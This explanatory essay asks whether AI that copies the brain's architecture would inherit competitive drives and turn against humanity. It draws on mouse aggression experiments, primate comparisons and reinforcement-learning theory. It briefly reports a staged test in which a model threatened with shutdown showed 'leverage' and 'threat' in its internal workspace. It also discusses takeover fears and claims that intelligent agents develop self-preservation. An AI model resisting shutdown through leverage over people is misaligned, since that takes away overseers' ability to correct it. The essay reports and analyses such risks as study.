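# Could AI systems that copy the brain's architecture inherit competitive drives and become adversaries of humanity?

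## What is claimed, and what would count as copying the brain?

Brain-like AI is artificial intelligence that learns and makes decisions on the same main principles as the brain, whatever hardware it runs on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* traces AI's borrowing from the brain to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as simple logic devices and so laid the foundation for artificial neural networks. Several groups now hope to reach human-level AI by copying much more of the brain. Brains evolved in animals that fought over food, mates and rank, and some people fear that a machine that learns for itself and has a brain's design would also want to win, and would eventually become humanity's rival.

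*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, describes the fear, familiar from films, that machines could turn on people and take over as the dominant form of "life" on earth. Zador and LeCun think this fear rests on a misunderstanding of AI. Others take it more seriously but trace the desire for power to a different source. *the selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects competition between companies and armies to produce selfish AI. Its author had assumed that selfishness could plausibly arise only through natural selection.

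### The argument in five steps

Few people defend the whole argument in one place. Different writers hold different parts of it, and the parts join up like this:

1. Brains run on competition.
2. That competition motivates the brains' owners, who want to beat their rivals.
3. An AI that copies the brain's architecture copies the motivation too.
4. A system that goes on learning by itself keeps the motivation or strengthens it.
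5. The result is conflict between the AI and humanity.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step. As an illustration, if each step had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 33% (0.8⁵).

Refuting the argument that brain-like AI would inherit competitive drives would not show that such AI is safe. A machine with no wish to beat anyone might still take things that people need, because resources help with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this thesis instrumental convergence. Such a machine would also count as an "adversary", which here means an agent that knowingly acts against human interests, whether from hostility or because humans stand in the way of its goals.

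### What "competition" refers to

"Competition" has at least three meanings here. The step from brains that work through competition to people who want to win looks short mainly because the same word describes both.

Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes a computer model of how signals compete inside a brain, built recently by a team from Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook. In the model's version of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), excitatory neurons compete to signal inhibitory neurons to shut the others down, so only a few cells stay active for a given input. The researchers gave the model a task they had earlier given to laboratory animals, sorting patterns of dots into two categories. It learned with almost the same erratic progress as the animals, though nobody had trained it on animal data. The model closely copies the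 brain's internal competition, but it only sorts dots and has no rival or reason to seek one.

A drive is a built-in source of reward or aversion, such as hunger. A competitive drive makes beating, outranking or harming a rival rewarding in itself. Animals can compete without such a drive, since two gulls fighting over a fish may both just be hungry. Even the human desire for status may not be a drive in this sense. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, grants in *I don’t think that theory [social status] explains quite as much* that people do come to want status, but he finds it implausible that genes could install "status" specifically as an innate goal.

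Another form of competition is selection between agents, in which some variants spread and others disappear, whether or not they have motives. Trees compete for light in this sense, and so do two chess programs on the market if customers keep buying one and drop the other. Hendrycks's worry is about this form of competition, and it would apply even to an AI whose internal structure was nothing like a brain's.

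Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Neuroscientists can show that signals compete in almost any patch of cortex, but this doesn't establish the competitive drive that the five-step argument depends on.

### How a machine comes to want something

Most work on motivation in machines uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring more of a numerical reward. The rule that decides how much reward the system gets in each situation is called the reward function. For example, the designers of an orchard robot might give it one point for every fruit that lands in its basket. At first the robot moves about aimlessly. Whenever it earns points, the software makes the actions that led to them more likely, and after enough trials the robot heads for the trees and picks fruit.

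Suppose the designers add a second rule that takes points from the robot whenever its battery runs low. This is a drive, the machine counterpart of hunger. The robot has to learn where the charger is, but not that an empty battery is bad. No rule gives points for ladders, so if the robot starts fetching them, it is because ladders lead to fruit. A ladder is then an instrumental goal, meaning one wanted only because it helps to reach another goal. If the trees were cut down to waist height, the robot's interest in ladders should fade.

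If a second robot joins the first in the orchard, the first robot's reward under the original rule is still F, the number of fruits in its own basket. It may well learn to race for the best tree, but only where fruit is scarce enough for racing to increase its harvest. Changing the reward to F − G, where G is the number of fruits in the other robot's basket, gives the first robot a competitive drive, because tipping ten fruits out of the other's basket now earns it ten points, even in an orchard with more fruit than both could ever carry. The version rewarded with F and the version rewarded with F − G use the same learning algorithm and differ by one term in one line of code.

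The kind of reinforcement learning that most resembles the brain, on Byrnes's account, is actor-critic and model-based. "Model-based" means that the robot learns a model of the orchard and can try out a plan in the model before it moves. The actor is the part that proposes actions. The critic is the part that estimates how much reward lies ahead, a quantity usually written V(s) for a situation s. After each step the system computes an error,

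δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Say the critic expects 4 points at the foot of a tree. The robot climbs, earns nothing yet, but finds a loaded branch that the critic puts at 6. With γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 5.4 − 4 = 1.4. Things have turned out better than expected, so the critic raises its estimate for the foot of the tree and the actor becomes readier to climb.

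In a well-known comparison, neuroscientists match this scheme to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, matches a region of the striatum to the component that calculates the value of actions, and the dopamine signal from the substantia nigra to the error δ.

The reward r comes from outside that formula, which doesn't specify whether fruit or victory is rewarded. The critic learns to predict the output of whatever reward function it is given. Whether a machine modelled on the brain would also have the brain's own rewards therefore depends on how much of the brain its builders copy.

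### Four degrees of copying

The shallowest way to copy the brain is to copy its hardware. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, reports on a machine from the company Cortical Labs in which living neurons control a robot. Although the machine uses real brain cells, it is close to the least brain-like case for the present question, because neurons on a chip aren't arranged as they are in a brain.

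Brain-like AI doesn't need special hardware either. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024), Byrnes points out that neuroscientists simulate neurons on ordinary silicon all the time. He adds that a server with 10,000 times the volume and mass of a brain and 1,000 times its power consumption would still be worth running. The brain uses about 20 watts, according to Quanta Magazine, so such a server would draw about 20 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about two dollars an hour, which supports his point.

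A builder can also copy the brain's learning rules. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use and weaker without it. The idea helped inspire the perceptron of 1958, the first neural network that could learn. According to Quanta Magazine, the perceptron read holes in a punched card, predicted whether the next hole would be on the left or the right, and adjusted its connection weights based on whether the prediction was correct. Such a rule determines how connections change but leaves open what goals, if any, the machine has.

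A builder who copies the functional layout goes further, reproducing the brain's main parts, their functions and their connections, possibly including the parts that supply drives. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo, the group behind Yamakawa's paper, has advocated this since 2015. It plans to write a software module for each organ of the brain, including the neocortex, the basal ganglia, the hippocampus and the amygdala (a structure involved in fear and other emotions), and to connect the modules as the brain does. Because few programmers know much neuroscience, the group first draws up a reference diagram of the brain's circuits and their supposed functions, which developers then build from.

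Step 3 of the argument is most plausible here, but much depends on what each module contains, because a module can be named after the amygdala without having any of the amygdala's inborn reactions. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also proposes an AI laid out like the brain. In this design, an off-the-shelf image-recognition program stands in for the visual cortex and a large language model stands in for part of the prefrontal cortex. The amygdala module recognises and regulates emotion, together with a module for the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe.

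The most detailed way to copy a brain is whole brain emulation, which simulates one particular brain neuron by neuron, closely enough to behave as that brain would. If a volunteer's brain were scanned and run as software, the emulation would have the volunteer's memories, grudges and ambitions, along with any competitive drive. No one has done this for a human being. Yamakawa gave two reasons in 2021: researchers cannot observe the activity of a whole brain in fine enough detail, and even if they could, they would struggle to work out from the recordings how the brain functions.

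### How brain-like are the AI systems of 2026?

Today's leading AI systems are not very brain-like by any of these measures. They are large language models built on the transformer, a type of neural network that companies train on enormous amounts of text and other data. Jed McCaleb, co-founder of the research organisation Astera, writes in the post *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026) that the overwhelming majority of AI research now goes into scaling up this one design.

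Standard AI systems run on conventional hardware, and their artificial "neurons" are arithmetic operations. According to Quanta Magazine, matching the complexity of a single biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. Standard networks have no counterpart to neuromodulators, the slow, widely spread chemicals that switch a brain from one mode to another. The main training method, backpropagation, identifies which connections to adjust to reduce an error, and it did not come directly from neuroscience. A transformer is a stack of near-identical layers, with no part that does the job of an amygdala or a hunger centre.

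Current AI systems do have some things in common with the brain. The neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and her team found that artificial networks and the human brain process sentences in similar ways. Byrnes observes that all the popular AI methods share certain ingredients with the brain, such as learning algorithms, and that some also use reinforcement learning or explicit planning. But he thinks the safety problems of brain-like AI have hardly any overlap with those of language models, and a lot with those of actor-critic, model-based systems. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta, says in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) that the two fields have diverged. A copied brain architecture is therefore an unlikely explanation for competitive behaviour in current language models.

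Some programmes do mean to change course. The best funded is probably Astera's, to which McCaleb says the organisation has committed over $1 billion for the coming decade. He hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead it, alongside the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, whose group studies how the brain builds perception. McCaleb argues that current systems cannot learn continuously from experience as people do, and that they need huge datasets where people need a handful of examples. He is promoting an alternative, which is a reason to treat his criticism with some caution. He also expects brain-inspired systems to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", which is nearly the opposite of the fear under discussion, but he gives no mechanism for this. The research questions on Astera's *Neuro-AI* page cover planning, continual learning, the structure of the neocortex and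 how an agent links rare rewards to the actions that earned them, but not which rewards the agent should have.

The Thousand Brains Project also focuses on the cortex. It follows Jeff Hawkins's theory that each cortical column, a small repeating unit of the neocortex, learns its own models of the world through movement. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) presents the first working implementation, an open-source system named Monty whose "learning modules" imitate these columns. In the project's video update *2025/12* (2025), Hawkins said the goals for 2026 include a wider community of developers and new capabilities for Monty.

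Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, want to copy more of the brain than that. In *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence*, they build on BrainCog, a software platform with spiking neurons (units that exchange brief pulses, as real neurons do), biological learning rules and models of particular brain regions. Their plan has five levels. Motivation and emotion belong to the level called the "Autonomous Self". The plan places a "Social Self" above it, which should understand other minds, cooperate and follow social norms. They intend the machine to have empathy. Whether copying motivation and emotion would also copy rivalry depends on where in the brain rivalry comes from.

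## Where does competition sit in the brain?

Neurons suppress one another nearly everywhere in the nervous system, but the wish to beat a rival seems to depend on far fewer circuits. Researchers can switch some of these circuits on and off in mice. Anyone who copied the brain could hardly avoid copying the suppression between neurons, so it matters whether this suppression alone would make a machine competitive.

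### How neurons compete

Lateral inhibition occurs when an active neuron dampens the neurons beside it. In the eye, this sharpens edges. A cell just on the bright side of an edge has some neighbours in the dark, which inhibit it only weakly, so it fires more than cells in the middle of the bright patch.

Stronger inhibition can produce a winner-take-all circuit, in which one unit stays active and silences the rest. Take two units, A with an input of 1.0 and B with an input of 0.8, and let each inhibit the other with a weight of 1.1. Each unit's activity moves towards its own input minus 1.1 times the other's activity, and it cannot fall below zero:

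a = max(0, 1.0 − 1.1b)

b = max(0, 0.8 − 1.1a)

Suppose both units start at zero and cover half the distance to their targets at every step. After one step, A is at 0.50 and B at 0.40. A then lowers B's input by 0.55, while B lowers A's by only 0.44, so the gap widens. After four steps they are at 0.64 and 0.21, after six at 0.77 and 0.09, and they settle at 1.0 and 0. B's target is then 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, which counts as zero, so B no longer lowers A's input. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.1, both units would stay active, at 0.8 and 0.4.

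An animal can't turn left and right at once, and circuits like this let it settle on one option. The Dartmouth-led model that learned to sort dot patterns relies on the same kind of competition. Ordinary software does something similar when it picks the largest number in a column. Transformers contain a milder version. Their attention mechanism divides a fixed amount of weight among the words read so far, so one word can gain weight only if others lose it.

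"Winner" is only a figure of speech here, since unit B had no desires and lost nothing. The circuit also doesn't favour rivalry over other behaviour. If A's activity made an animal share its food and B's made it grab food, the circuit in the example would make the animal share.

### Competition for the workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes competition on a larger scale. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness on tasks such as recognising faces or keeping balance. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other processors. The workspace holds very little at a time, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

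In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed the theory, describe what this competition looks like in the brain. About 250 milliseconds after a picture appears, activity either dies away or suddenly amplifies itself and spreads, which they call ignition. A picture so faint that people see it only some of the time can produce either outcome. While one thing occupies the workspace, others have to wait or go unnoticed, as when people absorbed in a task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit.

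In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. They selected the patterns only for being easy to put into words, but these also carried the model's silent reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did badly on problems that take several steps.

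The J-space is small, accounting for less than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. When the model read lists of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the J-space at any moment, with newer words replacing older ones. Lists of related words gave a different result, because the model represented the words' shared category as a whole. But after eight animals, a single colour word was enough for colours to replace animals in the J-space.

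Another experiment tested for ignition. Gurnee and colleagues took forty sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a numerical blend of two country names in varying proportions, using sixteen pairs of countries. In the model's early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content, the activity stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This resembles the two-unit example, in which a modest difference in input produces an all-or-nothing result.

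Gurnee and colleagues claim only "some degree of competition" for access to the J-space, and they are unsure whether it matches ignition in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache also consider ignition not yet fully demonstrated, but they read the blending experiment as evidence of limited capacity. They note that recurrent loops sustain the brain's workspace, whereas activity in a transformer passes through the layers in one direction. Gurnee's team also did not find the separate, specialised processors that compete for entry in the original theory.

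Even with these reservations, the result weakens the link between copying the brain and copying competition, because nobody designed a workspace into Claude. Dehaene and Naccache think training produced one because it is useful for flexible planning. If they are right, a capable AI may develop internal competition whether or not its builders copy the brain.

The same limited space can also hold very different thoughts. In a staged test in which an executive planned to shut the model down, words such as "leverage" and "threat" appeared in the J-space. After Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to explain its ethical principles if someone interrupted it, "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared there in the relevant situations. Only some thoughts can enter the limited space, but the limit doesn't make ruthless thoughts more likely to enter.

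### Could competing parts make a competitive whole?

The best case for linking competing neurons to competitive behaviour starts with an idea that Harry Klopf, a US Air Force researcher, set out most fully in his 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron*. Klopf proposed that every neuron seeks its own reward, with excitation as its "pleasure" and inhibition as its "pain". In his theory, when a neuron fires, the connections that were active just beforehand can change for a short time. Further excitation during that time strengthens the excitatory connections among them, making the neuron more likely to fire in the same situation, while inhibition strengthens the inhibitory ones and makes it less likely to fire.

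Klopf thought that brains pursue goals because their cells do. His idea helped inspire Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, whose later work laid much of the foundation of modern reinforcement learning. One could extend the idea to rivalry, although that goes beyond Klopf's claim. If billions of cells compete for excitation and each gains by silencing its neighbours, perhaps an animal made of such cells, or a machine that copies them, will treat other agents the same way.

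A property of the parts need not belong to the whole. Sometimes it does, as when red bricks make a red wall, but anyone who claims this has to show how the property carries over. In the lymph nodes, for example, immune cells compete for fragments of a virus, and those that bind them best multiply. This competition improves a person's antibodies without making the person more competitive.

Klopf's scheme offers a way for reward-seeking, but not rivalry, to carry over from cells to brains. A network of hedonistic neurons pursues whatever outside events excite its cells. If sugar on the tongue excites them, the network will learn to look for sugar. It would learn to seek others' defeat only if its wiring turned a rival's loss into excitation. That would be a competitive drive, like the orchard robot's reward of F − G, and someone would have to add it separately. Most neuroscientists also no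 longer look for reward in each cell's own excitation. In the standard account, dopamine neurons broadcast a shared signal to large parts of the brain.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

If a competitive drive needs its own source of reward, locating the drive means finding where in the brain such sources are. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts by how each part gets its contents.

The learning subsystem learns from scratch within a lifetime. By his estimate, it makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. Early in life its outputs are useless, like those of an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes with most of its rules in place. It runs reflexes that must work from birth and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

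The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes the model sympathetically in an essay for Asterisk. He writes that humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. Byrnes attributes the difference mainly to what the steering subsystem rewards.

Inborn circuits contain no concept of a chess title, yet people care a great deal about losing one. Byrnes explains this with learned circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes activity in the learning subsystem as input and predicts one particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying or fleeing. Learning keeps the connections that improve the prediction and weakens the others. After enough experience, the thought of losing the title can set off an inborn reaction. Byrnes explains sympathy and the desire for approval in a similar way.

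If he is right, a builder could copy the learning subsystem and write a new steering subsystem, producing an AI that learns as people do but doesn't inherit their competitive drives. Hawkins makes a similar distinction between the "old" and "new" brain.

Byrnes sorts brain parts into two subsystems by whether they learn from scratch. He admits that this resembles the triune brain, a theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a "reptilian" brain lies under an emotional one, with a rational neocortex on top. Neuroscientists have discarded that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers. Byrnes replies that his division doesn't depend on when the parts evolved, and that both subsystems have existed for at least half a billion years. This answers the evolutionary objection, but he still has to show that he has drawn the line between the subsystems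 in the right place.

Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and says that Byrnes has not fully worked out how Thought Assessors or particular social instincts map onto real circuits. Testing the details would probably take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Marblestone also notes that structures in the steering subsystem change with experience, though much less than the cortex.

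On the other side, a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, cited in Asterisk, found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lies in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had built many specific rules into those areas and left the cortex as a more general learner. But this evidence is indirect and not specific to rivalry. Experiments on fighting mice are more directly relevant.

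### Attack and the hypothalamus

Researchers have long known that electrically stimulating certain parts of the brain can make an animal attack. The review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* lists such experiments on the medial hypothalamus of cats, rats, chickens and monkeys. Current also excites nerve fibres passing through the area, so these experiments could not show exactly which cells caused the attacks.

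Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons fire in response to light. They injected male mice with a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive channel, aiming at the lower outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus on one side, and implanted an optical fibre above it. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but with the light on, 11 of the 16 did so within four to five seconds. Nine of those 11 did it again in a second session some days later.

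The light could even make the mice attack an inflated glove. Two of eight attacked it when it lay still, and six of eight did when someone moved it. When a mouse was alone in the cage, though, the light had little visible effect beyond some extra exploring. Stimulating neighbouring regions in five other mice produced no attacks.

Lin and colleagues tested whether ordinary fights depend on the same cells by giving 33 male mice a channel that silences neurons when the animal receives the drug ivermectin. The silenced mice took longer to start a fight and spent less time attacking, and a quarter didn't attack at all. Silencing the cells did not change their behaviour towards females. Their aggression was back to normal eight days later.

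The team also recorded from 104 cells in this region and found competition between neurons. Of 18 cells that responded selectively to males, 14 fell below their resting activity when the mouse met a female. Light stimulation triggered attacks on females in over 80% of trials before mating, but often failed to do so during mating. One set of neurons appears to suppress another here, which prevents a fight.

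A mouse that attacks a glove when the light comes on may not want to fight, because the light might simply trigger the movements of attack, much as a tap on the knee triggers a kick. In 2016 Lin's laboratory at New York University tested whether mice would work for a chance to attack. The researchers put a panel with two holes into a male's home cage. If he poked his nose into one hole, a submissive male that had lost many fights arrived a few seconds later and stayed for five to ten seconds. Poking the other hole did nothing. The mice received no food or water as a reward.

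Of 76 male mice, 43 learned to poke the hole that brought a victim, and by the last day of training they attacked on about 97% of trials. They were not simply looking for company, since they poked less when a perforated enclosure protected the other mouse. They also poked less when the researchers replaced the habitual loser with a male that had not been defeated. Silencing the same hypothalamic region made the mice seek fights less, and stimulating it made them seek fights faster.

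This is probably the clearest evidence of a competitive drive in these experiments, because the reward was the chance to attack. The drive also varied considerably among the males. The other 33, or 43%, never came to prefer the hole that brought a victim, although mice of this kind readily learned a similar task for water.

One detail fits less well with a sharp division between learning and steering. Early in training, the hypothalamic cells became active only after the other mouse arrived. Once the mice had learned the task, the cells' activity was already rising around the time of the poke, with no other mouse present. The recordings don't show whether the hypothalamus itself learns or receives predictions from parts of the brain that do, as Byrnes's Thought Assessors would require.

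### Winning and the cortex

Mice also settle rank without biting. In the tube test, two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends, and one has to back out. Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, used light to control neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Activating these neurons made mice win at once, and inhibiting them made mice lose. According to Zhejiang University (2017), where team leader Hailan Hu works, the stimulation made timid mice bold, and they almost always won confrontations with other mice.

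When Zhou's team strengthened the connections to this region from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, the mice's rise in rank lasted longer. Winning repeatedly seems to act on the same connections. The new rank also carried over to a different contest. Scientific American reports that when the researchers put cage mates on an ice-cold floor with one warm corner, the newly dominant mice spent more time in the corner than they had when they ranked lower, even with the stimulating light off.

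Other experiments support a role for the prefrontal cortex. *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit* reports that the same stimulation also made mice push more, although subordinates showed only a tendency to rise in rank. The review *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior* describes earlier work in which strengthening prefrontal connections with added proteins raised a mouse's rank and weakening them lowered it.

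These results suggest that rivalry doesn't depend only on "old" parts of the brain. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex, which belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem and to Hawkins's new brain, turns losers into winners. A builder who copied only the cortex would therefore still be copying a region that helps determine who wins.

The circuit that determines which mouse wins may not make it want to win. Scientific American reports that Hu's mice did not become more aggressive or attack newcomers to their cage, and that their testosterone did not change. Hu stresses persistence in Science News' *Brain activity helps build an alpha male*. A mouse whose circuit made it persist in whatever it was doing would win both tube contests and warm corners, even if it cared only about getting through the tube and keeping warm. The evidence for a competitive drive in the cortex would be stronger if mice worked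 for the chance to have a tube contest even when they had nothing to gain from it, as Lin's mice worked for the chance to attack.

On this reading, the cortex controls how hard an animal pushes and learns from past wins when pushing works, while the reward comes from elsewhere. This seems more likely, but the tube test can't show which reading is right. The test also measures only pairs of mice, and the researcher James Curley told Science News that the same mechanism may not explain dominance in every setting.

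The brain has no single dominance centre that a builder could remove, and the cortex does not control rank alone. *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata* reports that stimulating midbrain neurons raised the rank of mice. *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit* found that top-ranking males had more activity than low-ranking ones in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex but less in part of the anterior cingulate cortex.

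A system that copied only the layout of the prefrontal cortex would also lack the history of winning that an emulation of a dominant mouse's brain would include.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Species with very similar brains can differ in how violent they are towards rivals, which suggests that rivalry does not come from the general design of a brain. Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives. Their lineages split within roughly the last two million years, and their brains are similar in size and layout. Yet groups of male chimpanzees patrol their borders and sometimes kill members of neighbouring communities, while bonobo communities often meet, feed and groom together.

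In 2014, the primatologist Michael Wilson and his colleagues compiled five decades of field records and counted 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings by chimpanzees in 18 communities, and one suspected killing by bonobos in four communities. At the chimpanzee rate, four communities would have had about 34 killings. The comparison is rough because researchers have not watched every community for equally long, but the gap is very large.

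In 2024, however, Maud Mouginot's team reported that male bonobos behaved aggressively towards other males almost three times as often as male chimpanzees did. The two species differ most in the form their rivalry takes. Bonobos often scuffle within their group, while chimpanzees are violent less often but sometimes kill.

Comparisons of chimpanzee and bonobo brains have found differences in the amygdala and in its connections with the frontal lobe, which may partly explain why the two species compete so differently. Their circumstances could also play a part. Bonobos live south of the Congo River, where there are no gorillas to share the food with, and females who can feed close together may find it easier to form alliances against aggressive males. Whatever the causes, brains with nearly the same architecture support very different kinds of rivalry, so copying that architecture in outline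 would not determine how a machine treats its rivals.

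## Can a designer copy the brain's intelligence and leave out its drives?

Jeff Hawkins, whose theory of cortical columns guides the Thousand Brains Project, thinks a designer can copy the brain's intelligence without its drives. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he proposes copying only the neocortex, which he calls the new brain, and leaving out the older parts, which he holds responsible for hunger, fear and greed. If intelligence and drives can be separated this way, step 3 of the five-step argument fails for any AI that copies only the intelligent part.

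### The neocortex as a map

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes the neocortex as a sheet that makes up about 75% of the brain and repeats much the same circuit throughout. Thousands of its roughly 150,000 columns may hold a model of the same coffee cup, and a kind of vote among them settles what the person is looking at.

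None of this gives the neocortex goals of its own. Hawkins compares it to a map, which a traveller can use for good or ill but which has no motivation itself. In his example, a hungry person's old brain signals a need for food, and the neocortex's model contains two places where there was food before, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The model represents both routes without ranking them. The old brain reacts to the thought of tigers with stress hormones and other signals, and the person drops the plan to cross the field.

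Hawkins says on the podcast that he studies only the neocortex, and that other parts of the brain are heavily involved in emotions and in whether people support each other or get greedy. On this view, a machine with only an artificial neocortex would have no motives such as greed or hunger unless its designers deliberately added them.

Byrnes's model of the brain helps explain why an inborn wish to win would be hard to store in the cortex. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, gives the example of a mouse that flees from birds. A dark shape growing larger overhead often means a bird is diving, and mice have an inborn circuit for running away from it. On Byrnes's account, genes can't build that circuit on the visual cortex because no neuron there has a fixed meaning at birth. Experience determines which neurons come to respond to dark shapes, so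 genes can't specify which ones to connect to the escape circuit. Mice instead use the superior colliculus, a second visual system in the brainstem whose cells have fixed functions.

The same reasoning should apply to a reward for seeing a rival lose. If the cortex starts out blank, the detectors that trigger such a reward must lie outside it, so a designer who copied only the cortex would not copy the reward. But it is uncertain how blank the cortex is. Hawkins himself says that people are not born as blank slates, and he thinks language is partly built in.

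### Intelligence without the urge to dominate

Zador and LeCun reach the same answer by arguing from evolution. Their Scientific American article defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but do not make it want to. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as often violent primates, when intelligence helped individuals gain rank and have offspring.

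Their best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy. The males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Males and females of one species have much the same brain and presumably much the same intelligence, so something else must explain the difference. Female orangutans, also among the most intelligent animals, do not seek dominance.

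Frogs support the same conclusion. Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cortex, makes up 87% of the brain's volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees and only 22% in frogs. Male frogs still wrestle over mates, so rivalry evidently needs little intelligence. Considerable intelligence can also exist with little rivalry.

Zador and LeCun are less convincing when they suggest that dominance-seeking is linked to testosterone, because the mice in Hailan Hu's experiments rose in rank without any change in testosterone.

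Zador and LeCun argue that AI never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. (Whether competition between AI systems amounts to a kind of natural selection is a separate question.) That is a good argument about machines that engineers design from scratch. But the brain did go through natural selection, and a copy can have features that the copy itself never needed. Engineers who copied a cat's paw in every detail would copy the claws too, even if their machine never had to hunt. So the evolutionary argument works for brain-like AI only if builders can leave the drives out.

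### Do drives come with general intelligence?

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, doubts in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that a designer can copy the brain's intelligence and leave out its drives. He argues that no owner can tell a robot waiter in advance how to handle every spilled drink or lost child, so a useful one must set its own sub-goals, revise its plans and keep learning. He lists thirteen "performance attributes", including autonomy, self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning, and thinks even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all of them.

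Minai contrasts these with safety attributes such as obedience, honesty and transparency. A machine creative enough to solve unexpected problems can also deceive and disobey, and years of further learning may weaken the good behaviour it started with. He concludes that no machine can be both generally intelligent and perfectly safe.

He also makes the stronger claim that an agent without curiosity or a sense of self-preservation could not succeed in a hazardous and changing world. In his view, the drives of any generally intelligent agent form a hierarchy with self-preservation at its root, and more specific drives, such as risk avoidance and "dominance-seeking", develop from it. If he is right, leaving out the brain's competitive drives would not help much, because any general intelligence would develop some of its own.

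Much of Minai's case, however, concerns what a machine would be able to do. A waiter who can improvise can also lie to customers, but it doesn't follow that he wants to. Minai relies on his hierarchy of drives to explain why a machine would want to do such things, but he describes no mechanism that would turn self-preservation into dominance-seeking, and female orangutans preserve themselves without seeking dominance. He also defines general intelligence as the ability of an agent to exploit its environment "on its own behalf". This settles part of the question in advance, because a machine that did all the same things purely for its owner would not count as generally intelligent.

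A machine probably doesn't need a fear of death to learn, either. An animal killed by a fall can't learn from it, but a program in a simulated world can fall thousands of times and start again. A reward for making progress is enough to teach it to keep away from the edge. Minai's point is stronger for a robot that learns in the physical world, where every fall costs money.

Minai wants AI to become more like living creatures, with similar drives, because people would understand such a machine better and could teach it values in stages, as they teach children. He hopes for "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all of the time. People expect roughly the same of well-behaved humans and trained animals. He worries most about machines whose motives people could not understand.

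Anatomy provides another reason to doubt that intelligence can be separated from drives. Perception and motivation both depend on networks of broadly similar cells. Parts of the cortex work closely with the hypothalamus in emotion, and the brainstem handles some vision. Artificial networks that resemble the sensory cortex can already recognise faces, and engineers might need to make only small changes to such a network for it to want things in the loose, many-sided way that people do.

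This is speculative. It suggests that motivation might be easy to build from the same materials, but gives no reason to think it would appear without anyone building it. A pocket calculator can contain the same kind of chip as an alarm clock, but it won't sound an alarm unless someone designs it to.

### Why a cortex alone is not enough

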